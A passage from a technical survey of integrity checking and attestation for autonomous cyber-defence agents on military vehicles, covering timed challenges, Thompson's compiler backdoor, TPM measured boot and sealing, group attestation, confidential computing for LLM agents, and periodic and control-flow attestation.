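Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues (2012), in *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, answered with a version for ordinary office computers. They tested it on 31 identical Windows machines, sending the challenges across ten network links. Their best forgery took only 1.7 per cent longer than the genuine routine, but they could still clearly measure the difference. In the genuine runs, no machine produced more than two results in a row outside the limits set from another machine, so an administrator could avoid most false alarms by waiting for a third in a row. They also changed the routine to counter one of the attacks that Castelluccia and colleagues had described,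 and noted that another causes a detectable delay.

The reply argues convincingly that the method can work on a real network, but it doesn't answer all of the criticism. Kovah and colleagues could not prove that their routine was the fastest possible either. An outside team broke their system with attacks that exploit the interval between checking the code and using it. Kovah and colleagues describe the method as giving "robust tamper-evidence, rather than tamper-proofing", which is a fair summary of their results.

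The theory drew criticism too. Armknecht, Sadeghi and colleagues (2013) objected that designers had discussed the goals and assumptions of software-only checks only vaguely, which limited confidence in their security claims. A proof that the genuine routine was the fastest possible came later still, for a different computation. Gligor and Woo (2019), in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, looked for a task that no program could complete with less time and memory than the genuine one, even if the intruder had unlimited computing power. Their solution treats the contents of memory as the coefficients of a polynomial. If memory holds the words v₀ to v_d, the machine must compute

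H = Σ (vᵢ ⊕ sᵢ) xⁱ (mod p),

where p is a large prime, x is a random number, and the values sᵢ come from k further random numbers that the verifier supplies. The symbol ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. In a detailed mathematical model of a computer, any program that returns the right answer needs at least k + 22 words of memory and (6k − 4) × 6d processor cycles, except with a probability of at most 3/p. With k = 64, this comes to 2,280 cycles for each word. Malware that stays in memory takes up space that the computation needs, so it has to make the computation late or wrong.

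Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TrustCheckpoints*, built a working version on an inexpensive ARM processor. The device restores a saved copy of its memory, then computes the polynomial 500 times over its 192 kilobytes of fast on-chip memory. To survive, malware has to keep moving itself to slower storage, and the delay reveals it. The prototype could detect a single added instruction, with almost no missed attacks and few false alarms. But the check takes about ten seconds and still needs a separate verifier, connected by a link with very steady timing. Kovah and colleagues wanted to keep checks near a tenth of a second so that users would not notice them. Ten seconds would be acceptable for a parked vehicle but probably not for a moving one. Restoring the saved copy would also erase anything the agent had recorded in that memory since the copy was made.

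Checking the main processor may not be enough. Gligor and Woo list malware found in the firmware of disk controllers, network cards and USB controllers, where it can survive a restart and reinfect the rest of the machine. They conclude that a verifier has to challenge all the devices at the same time, because an infected device could otherwise corrupt one that has already passed.

A vehicle without a radio link could still use a timed challenge if one of its computers tested another. For instance, the radio computer could challenge the navigation computer. The result would be only as reliable as the radio computer, and the internal network would have to keep the steering computer from helping the navigation computer during the test.

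### Ken Thompson's compiler

All of these checks compare a program with a version that somebody considers good. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, argued that even the people who wrote a program may be wrong about what it contains. He based the argument on the compiler, which translates the source code people write into the instructions a processor runs.

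Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. The first inserted a backdoor that accepted a secret password whenever the compiler translated the Unix login program. The second inserted both additions whenever the compiler translated a new version of itself. Thompson could then delete the additions from the compiler's source code, because the existing compiler would put them into every later version. Someone who read the source code of both programs would find nothing wrong.

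*Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture, records that Thompson later confirmed carrying out the attack inside his own organisation. A mistake in the hidden code made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself, and a colleague who noticed the growth uncovered the attack.

Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes the conclusion of Thompson's lecture: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Thompson added that an attacker could use any program that handles other programs, or processor microcode, and that attacks at lower levels are harder to detect.

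The main consequence for a defence agent is that, if a corrupted compiler builds it, the developers will compute the approved hash from the corrupted program. The agent will then be corrupted even on a machine that no intruder has touched, and it will pass every hash comparison for as long as it is in service. Signature checks failed to detect the SolarWinds attack for a similar reason.

Thompson's conclusion is more useful as a reason to protect the build tools as well than as a literal rule, which would exclude almost any computer because nobody builds the processor, the compiler and the operating system alone. The growing compiler also shows that such an attack can leave traces, although exposing this one took a programming error and an observant colleague.

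### Why no program can recognise every virus

An agent might examine a program, or its own code, to work out whether it is malicious without using reference values. Cohen (1987) proved in *Computer Viruses* that no such method can always be right, as part of a wider argument that complete defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems.

A virus, for this purpose, is a program that infects other programs. *Cure of Computer Viruses* sets out the proof as a few lines of code. It runs as follows:

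1. Suppose that a procedure D can examine any program and always decides correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Write a program, CV, that applies D to CV itself.
3. If D classifies CV as a virus, CV infects nothing.
4. If D classifies CV as harmless, CV infects another program.

CV does not behave as a virus in the third step, but it does in the fourth, so D is wrong either way. Therefore, no procedure can always be right.

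The proof does not rule out useful but imperfect detectors. A detector can correctly classify nearly all the programs it examines, and it can reject anything it cannot classify, although it will then reject some harmless programs. The proof also resembles what attackers do in practice. An enemy with a copy of the agent's detector can test new malware against it and keep changing the malware until the detector accepts it.

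The proof does not apply to comparing a program with a known good copy, because the comparison tests only whether two sequences of bytes are the same and does not predict behaviour. A computer can compare the bytes one at a time until it finds a difference or reaches the end. A program like CV cannot defeat this check, because any change to the approved bytes counts as a mismatch, whatever the changed program would do. Comparing hashes works the same way, apart from the negligible chance that two different files have the same hash.

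The people who approve the good copy must then answer the hard question. They can spend weeks on it, using machines the enemy does not control, but they may still miss something, as CrowdStrike's faulty update shows. A program can settle the integrity claim mechanically if its reference values and inputs are genuine, but the proof shows that no general procedure can settle the behaviour claim for every possible program.

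### Requirements on a trustworthy checker

Computer security has had a standard for checkers since the early 1970s. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, set it out for the reference monitor, the part of a system that decides whether a program may use a file or a device. The monitor has to meet three requirements:

- nobody can tamper with it;
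- no program can bypass it;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson wrote the requirements for access control, but they apply equally well to a component that checks an agent. An ordinary self-hash fails the first requirement, that the checker be tamper-proof, because an intruder in the kernel can rewrite the routine. It fails the second, that the checker always run, because the same intruder can skip the routine and send a clean report directly.

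Size is a less obvious problem, because a routine that computes a hash may be only a few hundred lines long but also relies on everything it calls. The checker that Kovah and colleagues built used functions from three Windows components, including the kernel, so they had to extend the check to cover large parts of all three. To work out the correct answer, the verifier then needed trusted copies of those components and of two others on which those components depended.

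A complete AICA, with its planner, learned model and knowledge base, is much too large to meet the third requirement. A separate and far smaller component therefore has to check it, from a place that an intruder in the kernel cannot alter, such as a dedicated chip or a more privileged layer of software.

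## Hardware-based measurement and attestation

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small processor, usually on its own chip, that stores measurements and keys and signs reports about them. A measurement is the hash of a component, which a verifier can compare with an approved value. Software on the main processor can use the TPM only by sending it commands from a fixed list. No command can write a chosen value into the registers that hold the start-up measurements or reveal the private key that signs the reports. Even an intruder in the kernel, who can send any command on the list, cannot rewrite measurements the TPM has already recorded.

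In *RFC 9334*, a description of attestation that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out that other components have to supply the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) with measurements. The TPM does not inspect the computer itself, so the value of its records depends on which software took each measurement, and when.

### Measured boot

In measured boot, each piece of software that runs at start-up hashes the next piece and sends the hash to the TPM before starting it. The TPM adds the hash to a register by the rule

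new value = H(old value, measurement),

where H hashes the two values joined together. The register returns to its starting value, zero, only when the computer restarts.

Suppose that the vehicle's navigation computer starts in three stages. Its first instructions are in read-only memory (ROM), which software cannot change.

1. The ROM code hashes the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and obtains m₁. The register changes from 0 to r₁ = H(0, m₁), and the bootloader starts.
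2. The bootloader hashes the kernel and obtains m₂. The register changes to r₂ = H(r₁, m₂), and the kernel starts.
3. The kernel hashes the agent's program and obtains m₃. The register changes to r₃ = H(r₂, m₃), and the agent starts.

Suppose an intruder has replaced the bootloader on the disk. The ROM code measures the replacement before running it, so the register holds a different value, r₁′. The false bootloader can then load an altered kernel and send the TPM the approved measurement m₂, but the register becomes H(r₁′, m₂), which differs from r₂. To hide the change, the false bootloader would need a measurement x for which H(r₁′, x) = r₂, and finding one is as hard as finding a second program with a given hash. Restarting the computer would clear the register, but the ROM code would then measure the false bootloader again.

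The record is reliable only if the software that makes it is. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a genuine bootloader while it runs can make it report approved values for an altered kernel and agent. A program built by a corrupted compiler, like the one Thompson described, also produces the approved hash. Nothing measures the ROM code, which is a root of trust, a component that everyone has to assume is correct, usually because the manufacturer vouches for it.

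Measured boot records an altered agent but still starts it. Many computers combine measured boot with secure boot, which blocks unapproved software from loading.

### Attestation

Attestation means giving another party signed evidence of what software is running. With a TPM, it works as follows:

1. The verifier, the party that judges the evidence, sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The TPM signs the nonce and the current register values with its private key.
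3. The computer returns the signed report with a log that lists every measurement.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, recalculates the register values from the log, and compares each measurement with its reference value.

The nonce prevents an intruder from reusing a clean report saved from an earlier day. The log needs no separate protection, because a false log would not reproduce the signed register values. Pioneer's timed test also begins with a random number, but it relies on the speed of the answer. TPM attestation relies instead on a key that the intruder does not have, so a slow or unsteady network does not weaken it.

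Birkholz and colleagues name the parties involved in attestation. The attester produces the evidence, the verifier evaluates it, and the relying party uses the result to make a decision. In the vehicle, the navigation computer might be the attester and the radio the relying party, which has to decide whether to act on the navigation agent's warnings. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's hardware, and a reference value provider supplies the approved measurements.

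The verdict can reach the relying party in two ways. In the "background-check" arrangement, the relying party forwards the evidence to the verifier, which returns a verdict. In the "passport" arrangement, the attester obtains a signed verdict in advance and presents it to any relying party that requests it. A vehicle about to lose contact could use a passport. The operators' verifier would judge the navigation computer before departure, and the radio would accept the signed verdict throughout the six-hour drive. But the verdict could become outdated during the drive, since Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that an attester's state may change immediately after it produces the evidence.

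A computer may take its measurements at start-up and sign them hours later, when a verifier sends a nonce. The nonce then proves that the signature is recent, even though the measurements are old.

Attestation can also help an enemy. A report lists software versions, so anyone who reads it learns which known flaws the vehicle still has. Encrypting the report solves that problem, though the transmission may still reveal the vehicle's presence.

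### What the AICA architecture asks for

The architecture by Kott and colleagues gives its most specific advice on these matters in Appendix F, by Edlira Dushku and Luigi Mancini. Dushku and Mancini recommend that every agent have an unchangeable hardware root of trust, such as a TPM, to provide reliable evidence of its software's integrity. They also recommend that agents use credentials protected by that hardware whenever they collaborate, partly so that an enemy cannot introduce a fake agent into the group and influence its decisions.

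They also warn that a TPM measures software only at start-up and does not protect against attacks on a running program. They conclude that AICAs need new techniques for checking each component while it runs, but do not propose any.

This is a serious limitation for the vehicle, because it starts at hour zero and the intruder arrives at about hour two. If the intruder changes only the running copy of the agent, the register still holds r₃, and every report until the next restart will be genuine, correctly signed and clean. In terms of Bayes' rule, the TPM sharply reduces the probability of a clean report from an agent altered before start-up, but leaves it close to 100 per cent for one altered later.

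Start-up measurements help detect changes to the goals file, whose stored hash an intruder could replace. If the kernel also measures the file at start-up, the TPM holds a record that nobody can replace until the vehicle restarts. If an intruder edits the file later, it no longer matches that record. This check can detect edits by an intruder who can change files but has not reached the kernel. An intruder in the kernel can show the original file to whatever makes the comparison and give the edited one to the agent.

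### Verification without a radio link

An agent out of contact cannot send evidence to its operators, so the evidence has to be assessed locally. The operators can make the decision in advance, install a verifier in the vehicle, or let another agent act as verifier.

Sealing means locking a secret so that the TPM releases it only if the registers match approved values. Before departure, the operators could seal the key the navigation agent uses to sign its messages. If somebody alters the bootloader, the kernel or the agent's program before the next start, the registers will hold different values and the TPM will withhold the key. The radio then needs no verifier, because a valid signature shows that the registers held approved values when the TPM released the key, as long as nobody has stolen the key since.

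An intruder who reaches the kernel after the TPM releases the key can copy the key from memory. The TPM can prevent copying by keeping the key and signing messages for the agent, but the intruder can still make it sign false ones. Sealing works better for a secret that the agent needs only once, such as a key that decrypts its goals file. After using the secret, the agent can send the TPM one more measurement, so that the registers no longer match and the TPM will not release the secret again until the computer restarts. An enemy can exploit the same mechanism to deprive the agent of its key by altering one byte of the bootloader.

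Birkholz and colleagues allow one machine to take several attestation roles. In one of their examples, the main module of a large network router collects evidence from the other modules and can also judge it. A vehicle could have a dedicated chip that sends the navigation computer a nonce every minute, checks the reply, and tells the radio and steering computers whether to accept the navigation computer's messages. The chip would need only a public key, a list of reference values, and code to check signatures and compare hashes. It would be small enough to come much closer than a complete agent to meeting Anderson's requirements for a trustworthy checker.

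A favourable verdict would prove that the TPM had signed approved start-up values within the past minute, provided that the intruder could not alter the chip or its list. It would not show whether anything had changed since start-up.

A chip like this could also force a restart. Birkholz and colleagues describe a hardware watchdog, a timer that restarts a device unless it regularly receives fresh results about the device's health. They intended it to counter ransomware that prevents machines from restarting. A vehicle's watchdog needs a verifier on board, because if the results came from headquarters, an enemy could restart the vehicle's computers by jamming the radio. A restart produces new measurements and removes malware that exists only in memory, but the vehicle has to manage without that computer in the meantime.

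Dushku and Mancini suggest that AICAs attest to one another. This needs no hardware beyond the TPMs, and the verifying agent could run on another computer in the same vehicle or in a nearby vehicle. However, the verifier may also be compromised, perhaps by the same malware. Birkholz and colleagues let the relying party require the verifier to prove its own condition first, but someone then has to judge that proof.

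Agents can reduce the problem by passing on evidence as well as verdicts. A compromised agent can declare an altered neighbour healthy, but it cannot forge the signature of the neighbour's TPM. A third agent that sends its own nonce and receives the signed report can repeat the comparison. If it accepted a report made with another agent's nonce, two compromised agents could give it an old report. A group of three or more agents could also vote on whether the neighbour is healthy.

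### Attesting groups of devices

A convoy or a swarm of drones may contain too many devices for one verifier to check individually. In *SEDA*, Asokan, Brasser and colleagues (2015) presented what they believed to be the first attestation scheme for large groups. When a device joins, it learns the approved hash of each neighbour's software and agrees a secret key with each neighbour. To check the group, the verifier sends a nonce to any one device. That device sends requests to its neighbours, which send requests to theirs, forming a tree. Each device checks the ones directly below it, adds up how many devices in its branch answered and how many passed, and sends the two totals upwards. The device at the top signs the final totals. In a group of s devices, the verifier accepts the result only if both totals equal s − 1 and the top device's signature and measurement are correct.

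The verifier therefore checks one signature however large the group is, and does not need to know what software each device runs. The following times are for a device with four neighbours, based on Asokan and colleagues' formulas for two research processor designs.

| Device | 8 MHz design | 24 MHz design |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary device | 0.86 seconds | 0.014 seconds |
| Device at the top of the tree | About 58 seconds | 0.36 seconds |

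Nearly all of the 58 seconds is the estimated time for one digital signature. The other devices use a method based on shared keys, which needs less computation. Storage is modest, at 168 bytes plus 20 bytes per neighbour.

They also simulated groups of 10 to 1,000,000 devices, assuming a delay of 20 milliseconds on each link. In tree-shaped networks, the total time grew with the logarithm of the group's size, because devices at the same level work in parallel and doubling the group adds about one level. In a chain or a star, it grew in proportion to the number of devices. A military convoy is likely to be small, so the million-device result matters less than the resources needed on each device, which any recent vehicle computer could provide.

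For very large groups, Asokan and colleagues suggest checking a random sample. With more than 100,000 devices, a sample of about 9 per cent gives a confidence level of 95 per cent and a confidence interval of 1 per cent. This would be a good way to estimate how far an infection has spread, but not to find a single compromised device, which a 9 per cent sample would miss 91 per cent of the time.

SEDA is poorly suited to a battlefield because it assumes that the network stays connected and keeps the same topology during the check, and it counts any device that does not respond as compromised. *PADS* (2018) was designed to address the need for constant connection. According to the literature review *Remote Attestation* (2021), devices in PADS use secure clocks to check themselves at the same moment, then exchange results until they all hold the same record of the group's state. A verifier can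 later obtain that record from any device. This suits vehicles that meet only occasionally, but each one needs a clock that an intruder cannot change.

SEDA also assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware. Asokan and colleagues say this may be false for military drones, and explain that an enemy who extracts one device's keys can forge the results for that device and every device below it in the tree. One remedy is to have each device checked by its grandparent in the tree as well as its parent, which protects the result unless the enemy has captured two neighbouring devices. Another is to detect missing devices, on the assumption that an enemy has to take a device away for some time to extract its keys. *slimIoT* (2018) describes one such scheme, SCAPI, in which a leader regularly changes the keys that the whole group shares. A device that is offline during a change misses the new keys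 and cannot rejoin.

That would catch a captured drone, but it would also exclude a vehicle that had kept radio silence for six hours. The operators would need some other way to readmit it, such as a physical inspection. The enemy could also cause healthy vehicles to be excluded by jamming them.

### Tracing the influence of a compromised device

A device whose own software is intact can still do the wrong thing if another device misleads it. After writing the AICA appendix, Dushku and Mancini addressed this problem with three co-authors in *SARA* (Dushku, Rabbani and colleagues, 2020). *SARA* gives the example of a smart light bulb that switches on when a sensor reports darkness. If an attacker makes the sensor always report bright light, the bulb stays off in the dark, and a check of the bulb's software finds nothing wrong.

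In SARA, each program hashes itself when it handles a message. It encrypts this hash, its input, its output and the evidence it received from earlier programs so that only the verifier can read them, and sends the result on with its message. Ordinary clocks on cheap devices drift too much to show which event came first, so SARA uses vector clocks. Each program keeps a list of counters, one for every program in the system. It increases its own counter with each event, and on receiving a message it raises any of its other counters that are lower than the sender's. If V_P and V_S are the lists attached to two events, event P could have influenced event S when

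V_P[j] ≤ V_S[j] for every program j, and V_P[j] < V_S[j] for at least one.

When the verifier finds an altered program, it can use this rule to list every later event that the program may have affected. The same record would help AICA operators. In the architecture's example of an infected maintenance computer, the radio refuses new configurations because the steering agent has warned it. If the steering agent later turned out to be compromised, the operators would want to know which other agents had acted on its warnings.

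Dushku and colleagues tested SARA in a simulation of small sensors with an 8 MHz processor and 10 kilobytes of working memory. Checking 250 programs took about 19 seconds. For 200 devices, the time rose from 25–30 seconds in a square 200 metres across to about 58 seconds in one 600 metres across, because messages got lost over longer distances. The simulation left out the protected hardware that the scheme's security depends on. The evidence also grows with every program that adds to it, but a packet on the simulated network holds only about 100 bytes.

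The harder obstacle for an isolated vehicle is SARA's need for a central verifier with copies of all the programs and a list of legitimate interactions. Without contact with the verifier, the agents could only collect the evidence and deliver it afterwards. SARA also relies on the hash of a program's stored code, so it misses attacks on the running program. *ARCADIS* (2021), a later protocol, extends the idea to some of those attacks, and its simulations suggest it is practical for small networks.

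### Protected execution environments

A protected execution environment is an area of memory that the processor prevents all other software, including the kernel, from reading or changing. Some designs protect a single program, while a newer kind, the confidential virtual machine, protects an entire operating system from the hypervisor that runs it. The processor measures what it loads into the protected area and can sign a report of the result, so a verifier can judge the contents much as it would with a TPM.

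An agent in such an environment could keep its code, goals and keys safe on a computer whose kernel an intruder controls. But a defence agent has to observe and change the system outside the environment, and the intruder would still control the kernel that delivers its log entries, carries out its commands and schedules when it runs. Birkholz and colleagues note that many of these environments have no trustworthy clock of their own, so the intruder might also mislead the agent about the time. The environment is therefore better suited to protecting a small checker, or the agent's goals and keys, than to fully protecting the agent's work from an intruder in the kernel.

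The most detailed design for AI agents comes from cloud computing. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system for agents built on large language models, designed for the case where an attacker controls the cloud company's hypervisor and storage. Omega puts many agents inside one confidential virtual machine with three privilege levels. A small monitor has the most privilege, the software that manages the agents has less, and the agents have the least. The language model runs on a graphics processor with similar protection, and Omega checks the agents' use of outside tools against a policy.

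Omega measures once the parts that rarely change, such as the platform and the model, and keeps the results. Each later report adds only what is new, including the user's request and the answer. The first measurements take 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, and requests and answers then add about 0.2 seconds. Omega also stores the agents' long-term memory in an encrypted log with a counter that can only increase, so an attacker who restores an old copy cannot pass it off as the latest one. A vehicle's agent would benefit from the same protection for its records of past attacks.

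Bodea and colleagues compared Omega with simpler arrangements on a set of web tasks, using a small language model. With Omega, each step took on average 7 per cent longer than with agents in ordinary virtual machines and 36 per cent longer than with agents in containers. Steps took 5 to 20 per cent less time with Omega than when every agent had its own confidential virtual machine.

These figures probably understate the full overhead, because they exclude the time spent on measurements and the prototype ran without separate privilege levels or measured boot. Bodea and colleagues estimated separately that switching between levels would add at most 0.03 per cent. They also used an automated tool to prove, in a mathematical model of the protocol, that a user who accepts a report has received a result from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that the hardware's own reports are sound. The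 wider design also assumes that a component, once measured, keeps behaving as its measurement implies, so it has the TPM's start-up limitation at a higher level.

These tests ran on a server with 192 processor cores and a data-centre graphics card, which a vehicle is unlikely to carry. But a vehicle could use the same layout, in which a small monitor has more privilege than the agents and measures the software that controls them.

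### When the enemy has the hardware

The security claims of Omega, SEDA and SARA all exclude physical attacks. That may be acceptable for a cloud company with guarded buildings, but an enemy may capture a military vehicle or drone intact.

In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky showed that a physical attack could extract secrets from a TPM, after he spent six months probing the chip's internal wiring. Since 2025, researchers have published much cheaper physical attacks on the protected execution environments of the main processor makers. The attacker connects a small device between the processor and its memory to read or change data that the processor is supposed to protect. In some cases the researchers recovered the keys that sign attestation reports.

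An enemy with such a key can sign a flawless report for any software, even on a different machine. A report from a platform that has been in enemy hands is therefore worthless, even if its signature is valid. Birkholz and colleagues similarly observe that an owner may trust a device on guarded premises but not the same device in someone else's possession.

Designers can confine the damage to the captured vehicle. Each vehicle should have its own keys, so that the enemy cannot use one vehicle's keys to impersonate another, and the other vehicles need a way to learn that they should stop accepting the captured keys. No vehicle should carry secrets shared by the whole fleet, even sealed ones. A vehicle out of contact may not hear about a capture for hours, so keys that expire after each mission would be safer than keys that last until someone cancels them. Hardware attestation can still help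 against malware that arrives over a network, since that malware cannot attach hardware to the memory.

### Keeping reference values up to date

Every legitimate update makes a reference value obsolete, which causes false alarms. If operators respond by ignoring failures, the check no longer serves its purpose. The problem matters enough in practice that the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, a list of working documents, includes a 2026 draft on how software makers should supply reference values to verifiers.

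Accepting several versions of a component at once makes updates easier, because vehicles do not all return to base on the same day. But if four components load at start-up and the verifier accepts three versions of each, the register can end with any of 3⁴ = 81 approved values. A verifier that reads the log can check each component separately and needs only 12 reference values. Sealing is less flexible, because the TPM compares register values and does not read the log. A careless update can therefore lock an agent out of its own keys. Under the current TPM standard, operators can avoid this by sealing a secret to their own public key, and the TPM will then release it for any register values they have signed.

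In SEDA, an updated device sends its neighbours an operator-signed certificate for its new software, and they replace the old reference value only if the signature is valid. A vehicle that was out of range misses the certificate and will reject the updated device when they are next in range. The device can send the certificate again, and the vehicle can check the signature without contacting the operator.

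An intruder may reinstall a genuine earlier release because it has a known flaw, and the release's signature will still be valid. The verifier has to remove that release from its list of accepted versions, but operators cannot tell a vehicle that is out of contact about a flaw they discover after it leaves. The vehicle can at least reject any release older than a minimum version, whose number it stores in a TPM counter that only increases.

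This upkeep is manageable for program code, since a few releases a year need a few new hashes. But security products also receive rule files, such as the one CrowdStrike issued in July 2024. These arrive far more often, and each needs its own approved value.

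## Checking integrity while the agent is running

The TPM's measurements date from start-up, but the agent acts later, sometimes by hours, and an intruder can alter it in memory before then. Run-time checks shorten this gap but cannot remove it, because some time always passes between a check and the action that relies on it.

How much delay is acceptable depends on the action. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, studied an emergency vehicle that asks a roadside unit to change the traffic lights. A verifier checks the roadside unit's software at regular intervals. The unit may grant the request only if the latest check found no tampering and two time limits hold:

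t_d − t_a ≤ F and t_d − t_r ≤ D.

Here t_a is the time of the evidence, t_r the time of the request and t_d the time of the decision. F is the maximum age of evidence the operators accept, and D is the time the vehicle takes to reach the junction. For a vehicle 100 metres away travelling at 20 metres per second, D is five seconds.

The researchers combined a driving simulator with timings from a real TPM and a real roadside computer. A model that ignored the security checks allowed a decision at every combination of distance, speed and evidence age they considered. With the measured timings, the system had to refuse decisions at a quarter of these combinations, always because the evidence was too old. Setting F equal to D made the limit strict, and a looser one would have led to fewer refusals. Still, changing the interval between checks had about as much effect as making decisions five times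 slower, and operators can change the interval without buying new hardware. A defence agent could follow a similar rule and require fresher evidence before deleting a program than before writing a log entry.

### Periodic self-measurement

The usual forms of attestation begin with a request from a verifier, which an isolated vehicle may not receive for hours. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, removed the need for a request. Their device measures itself on a schedule and stores the results until a verifier collects them. At time t it records

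M_t = ⟨t, H(mem_t), MAC_K(t, H(mem_t))⟩,

where H(mem_t) is the hash of its memory. The last item is a message authentication code, a short tag that only a holder of the secret key K can compute. The verifier also holds K. On the device, only the measuring code can read K, and other software can neither alter that code nor interrupt it.

The records need no protection. Malware can delete or change them, but it cannot compute a valid tag for a false one, and the verifier will treat a missing or damaged record as a sign of tampering. The clock must be protected, because malware could otherwise delete the record that exposed it, turn the clock back and leave. The device would then make a clean record for the same time.

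This arrangement suits an isolated agent because the device can measure itself without being in contact with anyone. The verifier also receives a history, which can reveal malware that has since left. On a 1 GHz test board, sending the stored records took 0.015 milliseconds, whereas a new measurement of 10 megabytes took 285.6 milliseconds. The records also need little storage. With SHA-256 and an eight-byte time, a six-hour journey with a check every ten minutes would produce 36 records of 72 bytes, or about 2.6 kilobytes. The device overwrites its oldest records when space runs out, so the designers have to provide enough for the longest likely period without contact.

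The weakness is that tampering goes unnoticed until someone reads the records. If only the operators collect them, they will not learn until hour six that an intruder altered the agent at hour two. The vehicle's on-board verifier chip could instead collect the records every minute. The chip would also have to hold K, unless the device signed its records with a private key. Carpent and colleagues allow such signing, but it makes each measurement slower.

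### The chance of catching a short intrusion

Suppose that the device checks itself every T minutes, and that an intruder who cannot predict the times alters the agent for d minutes before restoring it. Each stretch of T minutes contains one check, which is equally likely to fall at any point in it. The probability that a check falls during the intrusion is therefore

P = d/T, up to a maximum of 1.

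With T = 10 and d = 2, the probability is 20 per cent. More frequent checks raise it but take more of the processor's time. The last column below assumes that each measurement of 10 megabytes takes 285.6 milliseconds, as it did on the test board.

| Interval between checks | Chance of catching a 2-minute intrusion | Chance of catching a 10-second intrusion | Processor time used |
|---|---|---|---|
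| 10 minutes | 20% | 1.7% | 0.05% |
| 2 minutes | 100% | 8.3% | 0.24% |
| 30 seconds | 100% | 33% | 0.95% |
| 10 seconds | 100% | 100% | 2.9% |

The time needed for a check grows in proportion to the memory being measured. At the same speed, an agent that occupied a gigabyte would need about 29 seconds per check, so checking itself every minute would take nearly half the processor's time. A newer processor would be faster, but designers would still have to choose which parts to measure often.

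A predictable schedule is much worse. An intruder who knows it can restore the agent just before each check and alter it again just afterwards, controlling it undetected for almost the whole mission. Even an unknown starting time gives little protection if the interval is fixed. If checks run every ten minutes, an intruder who has escaped detection during one two-minute visit can return exactly ten minutes later and escape again. If the timing were random for each visit, the chance of detecting at least one of five such visits would be 67 per cent.

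Carpent and colleagues suggest using a random number generator, seeded with the secret key, to choose each interval within a lower and an upper limit. Malware must not be able to read the timer. However, an intruder who sees a new record appear knows that no check will follow until the lower limit has passed. Designers could avoid this by making the next check equally likely at every moment, whatever has happened before. The probability of detecting an intrusion of length d is then 1 − e^(−d/T), where T is the average interval. For the two-minute intrusion this gives 18 per cent, slightly less than before, but watching the records no longer helps the intruder. Some intervals will be long, however, and a 25-minute intrusion would escape detection 8 per cent of the time.

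Checks can also interfere with urgent work. Carpent and colleagues describe an 8 MHz device that needs seven seconds to measure 10 kilobytes. A steering computer cannot stop for that long. If urgent tasks may interrupt a measurement, malware can interrupt it too and pretend the reason was urgent. The researchers propose postponing an interrupted measurement until later in a wider time window, but acknowledge that somebody then has to decide which interruptions were justified.

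### Control-flow attestation

An attacker can also take over a program without changing its code. In a common method, the attacker sends the program more data than it has reserved space for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which may hold the address the program will return to when it finishes its current task. In return-oriented programming, the attacker replaces this address with a series of addresses that make fragments of the program's own code run in a sequence its developers never intended. Because the code itself doesn't change, its hash still matches the approved one.

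Control-flow attestation records the path that a program takes through its code as well as the code itself. It began with a system that Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, built for small devices. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the verifier divides the program into numbered blocks of instructions and computes a hash for each permitted path through them.
2. While the program runs, every jump from one block to another calls a measuring routine in TrustZone, a protected area of ARM processors.
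3. The routine computes Hᵢ = H(Hᵢ₋₁, Nᵢ), where Nᵢ identifies the block that the program is leaving.
4. At the end, the device signs the final hash together with a nonce, and the verifier looks for the hash in its list.

The hash chain works like a TPM register, so the final value depends on every block and on their order. Because each possible number of loop repetitions would otherwise give a different hash, C-FLAT hashes each path through a loop once and reports how often the program took it.

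The researchers tested C-FLAT with three attacks on a syringe pump's control program, which has about 13,000 instructions and ran on a Raspberry Pi 2. The first used return-oriented programming to make the pump dispense liquid without a command, which produced an unknown hash. The second changed the stored dose. The program stayed on a permitted path, but the loop count showed how much liquid the pump had dispensed. The third changed the table that interprets the keypad, so the program registered a key that nobody had pressed. The loop count showed which key, so a verifier who knew that nobody had touched the keypad could detect the attack.

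Recording the path added 1.2 seconds to the time the pump took to dispense half a millilitre. That is an increase of 0.03 per cent at half a millilitre an hour, and the increase was 0.13 per cent at the fastest rate considered. These percentages are low mainly because the pump is slow. A program that makes decisions continuously has much less idle time for the extra work.

Large programs also have too many paths to list. Thirty independent yes-or-no decisions allow more than a billion paths, and an AICA's planner would make far more decisions than that. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) explains that a verifier cannot feasibly recover the path through such a program from a single hash, so most recent designs send the complete log. The verifier can then follow the path step by step, but the device has to store and transmit far more data.

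### Recording a whole mission

Such a log can become very large. During a test flight, ArduCopter, a widely used drone autopilot, made more than 3.1 million recordable jumps a second. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *ARI* that recording them all with an existing method added 522 per cent to the running time, enough to stop the drone from flying.

The ARI system works like an aircraft's flight recorder. It divides the program into isolated compartments and records the program's path in detail only inside those that the developers mark as critical, such as the one that keeps the drone level. Elsewhere it records only when the program enters and leaves each compartment. It also records the values of critical variables. The isolation is essential because an intruder could otherwise use a compartment that isn't recorded in detail to corrupt a critical one.

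The researchers measured the cost on five programs, with four settings for each type of platform they ran on.

| Program | Platform | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| Drone autopilot | Raspberry Pi 3 | 6.7–17.2% |
| Rover autopilot | Raspberry Pi 3 | 9.5–15.4% |
| Syringe pump | Raspberry Pi 3 | 2.8–9.2% |
| Syringe pump | Microcontroller | 6.1–15.8% |
| House alarm | Raspberry Pi 3 | Under 0.1% |
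| Oxygen concentrator | Microcontroller | 1.9–4.1% |

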